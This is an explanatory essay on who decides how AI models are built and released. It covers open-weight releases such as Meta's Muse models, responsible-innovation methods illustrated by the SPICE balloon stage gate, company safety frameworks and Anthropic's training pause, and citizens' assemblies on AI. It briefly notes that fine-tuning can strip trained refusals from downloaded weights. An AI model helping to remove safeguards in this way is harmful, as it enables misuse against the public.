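# Open source, responsible innovation and public deliberation in decisions to build and release AI models

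## Who decides how an AI model is built and released

A general-purpose AI model is software that learns from very large amounts of data to do many different tasks, such as writing text, making images and producing computer code. The company that trains a model usually decides whether to build it, how it should behave, and how much of it outsiders may copy and change. Other people also claim a part in these decisions. Programmers who support open-source norms want developers to publish models so that anyone can study and alter them. Advocates of responsible innovation want researchers to think about consequences while a project can still change course. Supporters of public deliberation want ordinary people to learn about the issues and then give their views. Governments can also make binding rules.

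### Weights, safeguards and degrees of openness

Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, measures how far off the output was, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold what the model has learned. They are stored as computer files, and anyone who has these files, and the hardware and software to run them, can use the model without anything more from the company that trained it.

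The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two stages of training. Pre-training gives the model its general knowledge. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour, for instance by training it on sample answers or by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Much of this is fine-tuning, further training that adapts a finished model. Fine-tuning needs less computing power than pre-training, so people who could never afford to build a model can often afford to change one. However, the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise even to run and fine-tune, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues,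 2026).

Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse or block harmful uses. Some are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others are separate from the model, such as filters that check its inputs and outputs. A company that runs the model on its own computers can use both kinds. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals, and can remove those by fine-tuning.

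People can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls, such as a chatbot or an API (an interface through which other software sends the model requests). With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. The developer of an open-source model also grants the freedoms to use, study, modify and share it, and supplies what people need to do so. News reports often call any downloadable model "open source", but most such models don't meet this definition. Meta's Llama models, for example, came with restrictive licences and without the code Meta used to train them, so Bengio and colleagues class them as open-weight. Muse Glimmer, a small model that Meta published in August 2026, is also open-weight. Users can download and alter it, according to The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026), but they do not get everything that went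 into making it.

A developer can release a model in many ways between fully closed and fully open. It can offer only a chat application, add an API, or let customers fine-tune the model through that API while keeping the weights on its own machines. The OECD's *AI openness* divides a model into code, documentation and data (in which it includes the weights), and a developer can publish or restrict each of them separately. By the OECD's count, more than half of the foundation models on the market in 2025 were open-weight. *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (The Straits Times, August 2026) described open-weight models from the Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek as rivalling the top American systems, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their leading models closed.

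### The decisions in order

A developer first decides whether to build a model, then how large to make it and what data to use. Bengio and colleagues found that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop most advanced models, especially those they use only in-house.

Developers must also decide how the model should behave, including which requests it should refuse, how it should handle disputed subjects and whose preferences the training should reward. They settle most of this in post-training, but some of it depends on earlier choices. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that removing harmful examples from the training data can prevent hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though the model may lose some useful abilities. A company that hopes to publish its weights therefore has reason to plan for that before training begins.

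Next the developer decides what to publish, to whom and on what terms. It can use staged release, giving access to progressively larger groups and checking for harm between steps. It can publish a closed model's weights at any time but, as Tse and colleagues stress, it cannot close the model again afterwards.

The last decision is what to do after release, and the options depend on whether the model is closed or open-weight. The developer of a closed model can fix a fault for every user at once, cut off an abusive customer or withdraw the model. If the weights are open, the developer can publish a better version but can't make people adopt it. Websites that host the files can take them down, which will stop many casual users, but copies that people have already saved will remain.

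Without outside intervention, the developer makes all of these decisions alone, as Meta's record illustrates. In early 2023 the company gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to academic researchers and others it approved case by case, but somebody leaked them within about a week. Meta released later Llama models with open weights. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the company would need to be careful about what it opened. In April 2026 it released a more powerful model, Muse Spark, but kept it closed. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, said that early training had set off warnings, particularly about biological risks, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg paid $14billion for Alexandr Wang's AI*. He also argued that Meta could put guardrails around the model in its own products, but that these would disappear if it published the weights. In August Zuckerberg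 announced a return to open weights, beginning with Muse Glimmer.

Companies considered competition as well as safety. Opening a powerful model allows competitors to copy and adapt it, and Fortune (2025) gave this as the reason most leading laboratories keep theirs private. Meta had less to lose by opening its models while it did not sell access to them. It has since begun to build models that it can charge for.

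Meta also writes the rules for judging its own releases. Under an early version of its Frontier AI Framework, Meta would plan, evaluate and mitigate, and then decide in a central review with senior decision-makers. Meta's later *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* focuses on catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In August 2026 Zuckerberg promised that independent members of Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether releases met them, as Axios reported in *Zuckerberg* (2026). That power could be a real check on management if the directors use it, but it is still internal to the company, and the public does not choose the directors.

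### Four outside claims on the developer's choices

Open-source norms developed among programmers who shared code under licences that let anyone use it, change it and pass it on. In AI, they mainly concern what a developer publishes. The Open Source Initiative and the Linux Foundation have each set out what openness should mean for models, though Tse and colleagues note that the field has no single agreed definition. The norms are not legally binding, so the main consequence for a developer that publishes weights under its own restrictive terms is that informed people will decline to call the model open source. Licences are legally binding, but they mostly constrain the people who download a model rather than the company that made it.

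Responsible innovation comes from science policy. Its advocates want researchers to anticipate a project's effects, examine their own assumptions, include outsiders and respond to what they learn while the project can still change. Timing matters because once a model exists, its developer has spent the money and has strong reasons to release it, so an objection that might have changed the design can easily end up only being noted in the documentation. But somebody has to want the process. A public funder can make it a condition of a grant, but a company that pays for its own research can hold the workshops without changing its plans.

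Public deliberation means informed discussion among members of the public that ends in a collective judgement. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. An organiser sets a question, known as the remit, and names the population whose views should count. A lottery then picks a group that resembles that population, and the group learns about the subject, discusses it and reaches a decision. A citizens' assembly is the best-known form. The lottery matters because people who volunteer for an open consultation may not resemble the wider population.

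How much such a group can decide depends on what the organiser has promised. Ovadya and colleagues grade this from Level 0, where the developer or government decides alone, to Level 5. At Level 1 the public only advises. At Level 2 the public's decision takes effect unless the authority vetoes or amends it through a procedure fixed in advance. At Level 3 the authority has no veto, so long as the decision is feasible and within the remit. At Level 4 certain events, such as a plan to deploy a new model, also start a binding process automatically. At Level 5 the public also controls when and how such processes happen. A company could use different levels for different choices, for example by accepting binding public decisions on a model's behaviour but only advice on its release.

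Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, proposes that the public set values and priorities and that experts work out the technical implementation. Rose, who used to work on governance at Meta, points to current American efforts such as the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI. This division of labour seems sensible but is hard to maintain, because some decisions that look technical, such as how much risk is acceptable before a release, are value judgements.

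Formal safety regulation consists of binding public rules on a model's safety, backed by penalties or by the power to block the model. It is the only one of the four that can bind a developer who does not want to take part. Little of it existed when Bengio and colleagues surveyed the field in February 2026. Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, but most risk management remained voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of these practices into legal requirements. Government testing can also be voluntary. In August 2026, the Trump administration told developers that it would leave open-weight models out of its voluntary safety tests, according to two people who spoke to Reuters.

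| | Who decides | Whom it binds | When it acts | What follows if a developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source norms | Programming communities and the bodies that write definitions; each developer picks its own licence | No developer by default; a licence binds the people who use the model | Mainly at publication | Criticism, and loss of a good claim to the name "open source" |
| Responsible innovation | Researchers and their funders, with the outsiders they bring in | Those who commit to it, or whose funder insists on it | From before the project starts, while it can still change | Usually no legal penalty; a funder may withhold money |
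| Public deliberation | A group of the public, within a remit that the organiser sets | Nobody at Level 1; the organiser from Level 3 upwards | Whenever an organiser convenes it, or on a trigger agreed in advance | Loss of trust, unless a contract or law backs the promise |
| Formal safety regulation | Legislatures, regulators and courts | Every developer within the law's scope | At the points the law fixes, before or after release | Penalties, or an order that blocks the model |

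These approaches can be combined. A legislature could require companies to convene an assembly before certain releases, and a funder could require open publication. But if a developer funds its own work and no law applies, the approaches in the first three rows of the table have only as much influence as the developer allows.

### What "democratising AI" can mean

Companies often describe releasing a model as democratising AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found that people use the phrase for four different aims.

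Democratising *use* means making AI easier for many people to use, through lower prices, simpler interfaces or free downloads. Democratising *development* means helping more people to build and adapt models, for example by publishing weights, running training courses, providing access to computers or organising joint projects. More than 1,000 volunteers around the world helped to develop BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Democratising *benefits* (Seger and colleagues say "profits") means spreading the wealth that AI produces, through taxes, philanthropy or a promise by companies to give away part of any enormous windfall. Democratising *governance* means giving more people influence over decisions about AI, including whether a model should be widely available at all.

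These aims can conflict. Seger and colleagues describe an AI tool for discovering drugs. Relatively few people, mostly pharmaceutical researchers, would gain much from using it, and someone could use it to find new toxins. A community might reasonably prefer to let a few approved users run the tool and then make the medicines available to everyone who needs them. This would spread the benefits widely while restricting use, and it would also be democratic governance if the public had chosen it. Seger and colleagues conclude that democratic governance should take precedence, because wider access is only worth having if the people it affects want it.

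Meta's latest release shows that many people can use a model without having a say in how it is governed. On 15 October 2026, the company published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version of the model it had kept closed in April. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it runs on two Apple desktop computers, and many developers may use it for free. They can also fine-tune it with a training tool described in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). The release lets many more people use the model and develop it further, at least if they can afford the machines.

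Meta built Muse Spark Open and chose how it should behave. It added extra safety training because this version would have to work without guardrails around it, tested the result against its own framework, judged that it had passed, and wrote the licence. It published the weights with a model card containing detailed results and said that the full evaluation report would follow, so it took an irreversible step before publishing all the evidence for it. Anyone who downloads the model can retrain their own copy but cannot change the version that everyone else downloads. People who think Meta should have kept the model closed have no say in the decision.

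Meta consults the public on some issues through Community Forums, a form of organised public discussion that it began piloting in 2022, according to its *Governance Innovation* (2025). In its announcement of Muse Spark Open, Meta mentions no such forum on whether to publish the weights, and an advisory forum would have left the decision with Meta anyway.

Zuckerberg argues that access matters more than a vote. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he says that no single objective answer exists to what makes the best life, so people should each have the technology and decide for themselves what to do with it. This is persuasive for many uses, such as planning a family's meals, which don't require a public assembly. It is weaker when one person's use affects other people. A hospital can suffer a cyberattack from a modified model that nobody there has ever used. Access can also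 help defenders. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, said in July 2026 that it had used a Chinese open-weight model to fight off an intrusion because closed models restricted cybersecurity work. Everyone shares the risks, so individual users deciding what to do with their own copies cannot settle whether the help to defenders outweighs the added danger.

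## Deciding whether to build: the methods of responsible innovation

When a company debates whether to publish a model's weights, it has already built the model. Advocates of responsible innovation care more about the earlier decision, when the company could still build something different or nothing at all. But at that stage, hardly anyone can predict how the model will affect the world.

David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, change is slow and expensive. Stilgoe (2015), in *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, notes that people remember the dilemma better than Collingridge's proposed response, which was to identify what makes a technology inflexible and reduce those causes. If nobody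 can predict the harms, the next best thing is to keep the technology easy to correct, a property Collingridge called corrigibility.

AI models fit the dilemma fairly well. Before training, a developer can change a model's size, data or purpose at little cost. Afterwards such changes are expensive, and publishing the weights gives up most of the developer's remaining ability to correct the model. However, companies train models in series and can try small versions first, so they usually have some evidence about the next model before they commit to it. This evidence is imperfect because a larger model can have abilities the smaller ones lacked.

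### Four dimensions and their variants

*Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013), by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, is the best-known attempt to turn this thinking into a method. They define responsible innovation as looking after the future by collectively steering science and innovation now, and divide it into anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness.

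Anticipation means asking "what if?" Researchers consider what is likely, what is merely plausible, and what could happen if people used the technology in ways nobody intended. They can do this by writing scenarios, scanning for early signs of change, or carrying out a technology assessment, a structured study of a technology's possible effects. The aim is to prepare for several possible futures rather than predict one. Stilgoe warns that if ethicists spend their time on what would follow once a technology exists, they can make its arrival seem inevitable.

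Reflexivity means researchers examine their own assumptions and ask whether others would describe the problem the same way. A team that wants to build an AI tutor, for instance, might discover that teachers see the problem as large classes rather than a lack of software. A laboratory can encourage this by having social scientists or ethicists work alongside its engineers, or by adopting a code of conduct.

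Inclusion concerns who else should take part, and how early. Organisers can use focus groups, put lay members on expert committees, or hold larger exercises such as citizens' assemblies. Responsiveness is about whether the project can change direction because of what people have learned. Its methods include moratoriums, design processes that start from the values of the people affected, and stage gates, which are reviews a project must pass to get the money or permission to continue.

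Researchers are meant to use the framework's four dimensions together. Fondazione Bassetti (2013), in a review of the paper, quotes its warning against "piecemeal processes that highlight particular dimensions and not others". This matters because the first three are much easier to carry out than the fourth. A company can hold a workshop in an afternoon, but it may lose a year's revenue if it drops a product.

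René von Schomberg, who worked on the subject at the European Commission, had proposed a different definition in 2011. It describes a transparent process in which innovators and the rest of society become responsive to each other, to make both the process and its marketable products ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. This definition is more specific about the goal, which von Schomberg ties to values the European Union has already adopted. Owen and other British researchers objected to tying the goal to those values. *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective* (Murphy, Parry and Walls, 2016) reports that they thought the values should themselves be open to debate, and that they worried the Commission could use the term to make it easier to introduce policies it had already chosen.

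The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, adopted the 2013 framework that autumn but changed the words to anticipate, reflect, engage and act, or AREA. Owen said that the council "felt more comfortable" with these words and that the substance was the same. The substance is not quite the same, because researchers can engage with people without including them in the work. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, later produced a version for AI projects called CARE and Act: consider context, anticipate impacts, reflect on purposes, positionality (how a team's own background affects what it notices) and power, engage inclusively, and act transparently and responsibly. The Turing version does not give power to anyone, but it is the only one of the three lists that explicitly includes reflection on power.

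### The balloon that never flew

The framework had an early and unusually well-documented trial in climate research. The SPICE project (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) studied whether particles released high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Its engineers wanted to test a possible way to deliver the particles by floating a tethered balloon one kilometre up and pumping about 150 litres of water through a hose. The water would have evaporated before it reached the ground.

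The project came out of a five-day "sandpit" in March 2010, where researchers who had mostly never met collaborated and competed for funding. Murphy and colleagues found that the organisers had selected only two social scientists. One participant remembered that people discussed ethics at the start, but it "kind of got lost" and came up again only when the funders realised what they had funded. EPSRC then added a public engagement programme and said the balloon would have to pass a stage gate.

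Companies have long used stage gates to manage new products. According to WIPO's *Gate Progress Review*, reviewers decide "go" or "no go" by asking whether the team has accomplished enough, and managed its risks well enough, to move to the next stage. Owen widened the test for SPICE. The team had to show that it had:

1. identified the risks and managed them to an acceptable level;
2. complied with the relevant regulations;
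3. communicated the nature and purpose of the project clearly;
4. described possible applications and impacts, and set up ways to review them;
5. found ways to understand the views of the public and other interested groups.

On 15 June 2011 a panel of five interviewed the team. Macnaghten, a sociologist, chaired it, and the other members were a second sociologist, an atmospheric scientist, an aerospace engineer and an environmental campaigner. They decided that the project had met the first two criteria but had more to do on the other three, and gave it a "pass pending".

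That phrase caused a lot of trouble. A panel member told Murphy and colleagues that the panel had agreed that failing one criterion would mean failing altogether, which created some pressure to record weak results as pending. The panel meant that the project would pass if it later produced adequate answers, but the scientists seem to have understood that they had passed and had some paperwork left. Matt Watson, who led SPICE, wrote the next day that it had passed pending further effort. In September the universities announced that the test would take place within months, citing the stage gate as evidence that they were acting responsibly.

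By then newspapers and campaigners had taken an interest, and later that month an international coalition of campaign groups wrote to the British energy secretary to object. The funders postponed the test while the team consulted more widely. Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo (2013), in *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research*, describe 29 interviews, 12 of them with people from campaign and humanitarian groups and 11 with scientists, followed by a workshop for 15 people. They chose participants for critical but constructive views, so the results don't measure public opinion. Participants showed surprising agreement that the balloon posed no direct environmental risk but was contentious anyway. People objected to the purpose of the test, and one called it "the imaginary made real".

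*Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) describes a separate set of public discussions, with around 30 people in each of several British locations. The participants cared especially about whether anyone could control and reverse geoengineering technologies, which is close to what Collingridge had recommended thirty years earlier.

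Watson cancelled the balloon test in May 2012. (Murphy and colleagues give October, but Cressey's *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row* (2012) appeared in *Nature* on 16 May.) His statement in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012) gave three reasons. There were no international rules for this kind of research. Someone had applied for a patent on the delivery technology before the project began, and most of the team had learned of it only a year in. Settling these issues would take so long that a further postponement would amount to cancellation. Physics World's *geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* names the applicants, whom nobody accused of wrongdoing, as Peter Davidson, a consultant, and two Cambridge engineers, including Hugh Hunt, who was in charge of the balloon.

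It is hard to say how much credit the stage gate deserves for the cancellation. The panel never met again, so it never passed or failed the project. In a letter quoted in the University of Exeter's *Responsible Innovation*, a funding official attributed the cancellation partly to the reviews, but the university wrote that document to demonstrate the influence of Owen's work. Hunt's explanation was that EPSRC had not given the go-ahead, it was EPSRC's money, and the team had "had enough of waiting". This suggests the gate mattered, mainly because the body that imposed it was also funding the project. Most of the project continued indoors.

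The Reluctant Geoengineer's *Good governance for geoengineering* (2011), by Watson, quoted with approval Macnaghten and Owen's view that the funders should have had the framework in place before anyone conceived the project, and that the team should not have announced a date before meeting the criteria. Another panel member had a deeper worry that they were reviewing only a balloon, and that passing it would not show whether geoengineering was acceptable. The same can happen in AI, where each new model may look like a modest step from the last and nobody reviews the overall direction of development.

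### Impact statements at NeurIPS

AI researchers tried a much lighter method. For its 2020 meeting, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required each paper to include a statement of the work's broader impact, covering its ethical aspects and its possible good and bad effects on society. Researchers whose work was theoretical could write that the question did not apply.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) identifies themes in a sample of 300 statements. It records whether the statements described benefits or harms, how specific and certain they were, which areas they mentioned (such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment), and what they suggested doing about the harms. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) quantitatively compares the statements from all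 of the roughly 1,900 accepted papers by location, type of institution and subject. It concludes that a requirement to write these statements needs better incentives, clearer guidance, and more transparency and discussion. Both studies show what researchers were willing to write down, but neither could show whether writing it changed their research.

NeurIPS could reject papers on ethical grounds, and in 2020 it rejected four out of more than 9,000 submissions. But in 2021 it replaced the compulsory broader impact statement with a checklist item, where authors say whether they have discussed potential negative effects on society. They can answer no if they explain why.

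I think it would be unfair to treat this as a full trial of responsible innovation, because the timing was wrong.

A conference reviews a project only at the end, so authors wrote their statements when they submitted the paper, after they had finished the research. EPSRC had piloted an earlier check in 2009, in a funding call for nanotechnology to capture carbon. According to the University of Exeter, before receiving any money, applicants had to identify possible impacts and ethical concerns, appraise the risks and state who would manage them. AI has a few examples of earlier reflection, such as BigScience, the volunteer project behind BLOOM, where people worked on ethics and law alongside the engineers.

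### Company safety frameworks

The largest AI developers have created something closer to a stage gate for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other companies followed with their own. In outline, the company tests each model for dangerous abilities and, if it finds them, holds the model back until strong enough protections are in place.

Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on reporting by Bloomberg, explains how Anthropic's AI Safety Levels worked at that time. A model at Level 2 might give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably and not in more detail than a web search. A model at Level 3 could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge. If Anthropic could not immediately put the Level 3 protections in place, it had to weaken the model or postpone its release.

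In February 2025 safety staff warned Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei delayed the release, even though competitors were about to release their own models and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After nearly a week of tests the team decided that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

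Of the four dimensions, these frameworks do best on anticipation, at least for the harms they cover. A threshold for weapons is much more precise than a typical NeurIPS statement. But the harms they cover are mostly catastrophic. A month after the Claude 3.7 decision, Amodei told staff that AI might soon automate most technical tasks such as writing code, and no safety level covered such automation.

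They do worse on reflexivity, because a company that exists to build advanced AI is unlikely to conclude that it shouldn't. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to believe that good operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Inclusion mostly means involving outside experts. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review internal data and interview staff, which is real scrutiny, though METR does not represent the public.

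The record on responsiveness is mixed. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. But a company can also revise its own rules. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 protections before it had fully defined Level 4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy contained capability thresholds for Level 4, though these lacked the detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised. Changing a rule can be a sensible response to new evidence, but the change is harder to trust when the company making it is also the one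 that has to follow the rule.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

All of these cases concern release. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a delay at the point that matters most for responsible innovation, before Anthropic had built the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage of the announcement, an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" before training its next generation of models, so it put off pre-training by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Alignment means making a model behave in line with human values and intentions.) Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

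WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Infocom reported that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work and planned to move more than 100 others. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that the company had fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

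Anthropic passed part of the test of responsiveness, because it changed its plans before an expensive step and used the time to work on the problems it had named. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

But outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pre-training other models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. There is some evidence against that. By Tech Trenches' account, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October, where a false statement carries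 legal risk. So even Tech Trenches, a harsh critic, believes the company delayed something.

It is also unclear how much the delay cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay, but investors evidently did not panic.

The SPICE team had to answer to a panel it did not control, on criteria it had not written. Anthropic, by contrast, set its own standard, and in the passage announcing the delay Amodei gave a month but no measurable condition for starting. The company changed when it would train the model, but nothing in the announcement suggests that it asked anyone outside whether to train it or what sort of model people would prefer.

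### A worked example

Imagine that a company wants to train a model to answer the messages that patients send to their family doctors. Before the full training run, it takes the project to a panel of five people, of whom it has chosen two. A network of clinics is paying for most of the work, and its contract says that it will not release the money until the panel passes the project. The panel adapts the five SPICE criteria and publishes these conditions in advance:

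| Criterion | Pass | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | A small trial version recognises every emergency in at least 300 urgent messages | It still misses emergencies after two attempts to fix it |
| Compliance with law | Lawyers confirm that the company may use the patient records | The company has no lawful way to obtain the records |
| Clear purpose | The company publishes what the model is for and who is paying | It refuses to rule out selling patients' data |
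| Later effects | Each clinic names someone to monitor the model and can switch it off within a day | Clinics could not cope if they switched it off |
| Views of patients and staff | The company consults both groups and answers their objections in writing | They reject the purpose, and the company will not change it |

Anything between a pass and a stop is a hold, and during a hold the company may not begin the full run. This rule avoids the confusion over "pass pending".

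At the first review, the trial version has recognised all the emergencies in 150 urgent messages. A model that misses one emergency in 100 would still have about a 22% chance of doing this (0.99<sup>150</sup> ≈ 0.22). With 300 messages the chance falls to about 5%, which is why the panel chose that number. So the project is on hold for this criterion, although it passes on law and purpose.

The consultation causes a bigger problem, because patients say they don't want a machine to answer them, though they would like urgent messages to reach a doctor sooner. The panel would stop the project if the company insisted on automatic replies, but the company agrees to build a model that only sorts messages, leaving doctors to write the answers. The company has to run the safety trial again, because the dangerous mistake is now putting an urgent message at the end of the queue. The new version handles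 300 urgent messages correctly, the clinics name their monitors, and the panel lets the full run begin.

The company has lost several months and ended up with a less ambitious product. The process was worth having only because the company accepted that this could happen. A general-purpose model would be harder to review this way because nobody can list all its uses in advance, but the panel could still set conditions for the most serious uses and require another review before each expansion.

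### Objections

Responsible innovation can carry penalties, but only if a funder, a customer or the law imposes them. SPICE could not ignore it without penalty because EPSRC controlled the money, and the developer in the example above can't because the clinics do. A company that pays for its own research and answers to no panel can ignore it, and critics can reasonably say that these methods don't matter in that case. Amodei seems to agree that voluntary restraint isn't enough. He welcomed initiatives such as the White House accord, but he argued that a single company going back on its promises could put the public at risk, and he asked for legislation that could block training.

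Commercial pressure is a more serious difficulty, since it affects even people who want to be careful. Amodei described the short delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet as painful. In his November essay he recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop later ones, but Anthropic would wait only 14. UNN attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei replies that good behaviour can also be an advantage. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in those practices. Zvi accepts that this happens but thinks Anthropic also encourages everyone else to race by racing to build more powerful systems.

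Another defence, from a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, is that stopping alone could make things worse. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if a careful company gets to the most powerful AI first, and 60% if anyone else does. If the careful company has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, taking part raises the overall chance of a good outcome by a third of 20 points, or about 7 points. So it should apparently keep going, but this leaves out the effect Zvi describes. If taking part also makes everyone hurry, and the hurry lowers the chance of success by more than 7 points whoever wins, the company would do better to stop. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the companies making these estimates have a strong interest in the answer.

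Finally, a developer can consult people without giving them any power. Consultation can still be useful. In the example, the company learned something new about patients, and Stilgoe and colleagues thought the SPICE engagement had been worthwhile despite the discomfort. Consultation works best when people object to a feature the developer is willing to change. When they object to the purpose, as many did with SPICE, the developer has to choose between their view and its own project, and it is not a neutral judge. The SPICE criteria required the scientists to find out what people thought, but did not settle what would happen if people thought the research should stop.

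## Asking the public whether and how fast to build

The SPICE team learned that people objected to the purpose of its balloon test, but it had no rule for how to respond. A citizens' assembly is a more formal way to ask the public, and its sponsor usually promises to reply to the recommendations. Governments have held assemblies on subjects such as climate policy and electoral reform. Some political theorists now want one to decide how fast companies should develop more powerful AI.

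### How an assembly works

A poll is quicker and cheaper than a citizens' assembly, but Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only a broad idea of how people would judge particular proposals. Most people have never had a reason to study those proposals, and an assembly gives its members a reason to do so.

Snohomish County, a part of the Seattle area with more than 870,000 people, held the first American assembly on AI policy in spring 2026. Residents considered how the county government should use AI, if at all, but were not asked about building models. The assembly is still a useful example because reporters and organisers described each step.

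The organiser, a non-profit called Civic Genius, mailed 15,000 invitations to random addresses, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, and then used software to draw 40 people who together resembled the county's population. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* adds that staff took about 250 more invitations to social services and care providers to reach people without a permanent address. Members received $500 for about 40 hours, and the organisers provided childcare.

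On the first weekend in May, the members heard from experts and questioned them. The speakers included computer scientists, a law professor, a former prime minister of Norway and Al Hleileh, who runs the company Civic Marketplace. His company paid for Barrett and Greene's article, which is very positive about the assembly. Whoever picks the speakers has a lot of influence at this stage, because many members are hearing about the subject for the first time.

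The second weekend was for discussion. Facilitators moved people between pairs, small groups and the full room so that those who dislike speaking to a crowd could contribute. They also had members act out scenes, such as a caller with a heart attack trying to get help from an automated operator that didn't understand. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes an argument over a proposal that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%. Some members wanted a limit nearer 5%. Residents should choose the limit, because measuring a system's error rate doesn't determine how many errors they should put up with.

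In June the members edited their proposals and voted anonymously. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, a proposal needed more than 80% support, and 35 of more than 50 passed. By then 29 members remained, so a proposal needed at least 24 votes if everyone voted. If the county's residents were evenly divided on a proposal, 29 people picked at random would give it that many votes only about once in 3,700 tries. The actual odds are harder to calculate because the members had spent three weekends influencing one another.

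### Correcting for who volunteers

Sending letters to randomly chosen people doesn't produce a random sample, because most people ignore the letters and those who reply tend to differ from those who don't. Organisers correct for this with stratified selection, in which they divide the volunteers into groups and give each group the same share of seats as it has in the population.

Suppose 30% of a county's adults have a degree, and the organiser invites 10,000 adults at random. Six percent of the invited graduates volunteer, but only 2% of the others do.

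| | Graduates | Non-graduates | Share with a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invited | 3,000 | 7,000 | 30% |
| Volunteers | 180 | 140 | 56% |
| 40 seats by a simple lottery (average) | 22.5 | 17.5 | 56% |
| 40 seats by stratified selection | 12 | 28 | 30% |

The stratified lottery gives graduates who volunteer a 1 in 15 chance of a seat and non-graduates who volunteer a 1 in 5 chance. This difference cancels out graduates' greater readiness to volunteer, so 0.4% of each invited group gets a seat (12 of 3,000 graduates and 28 of 7,000 non-graduates).

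Organisers match several characteristics at once. Snohomish used age, gender, race or ethnicity, and place of residence. Four characteristics with four categories each would make 256 combinations, far too many for 40 seats. Organisers therefore usually match the totals for each characteristic separately and use software to find a group that fits all the totals.

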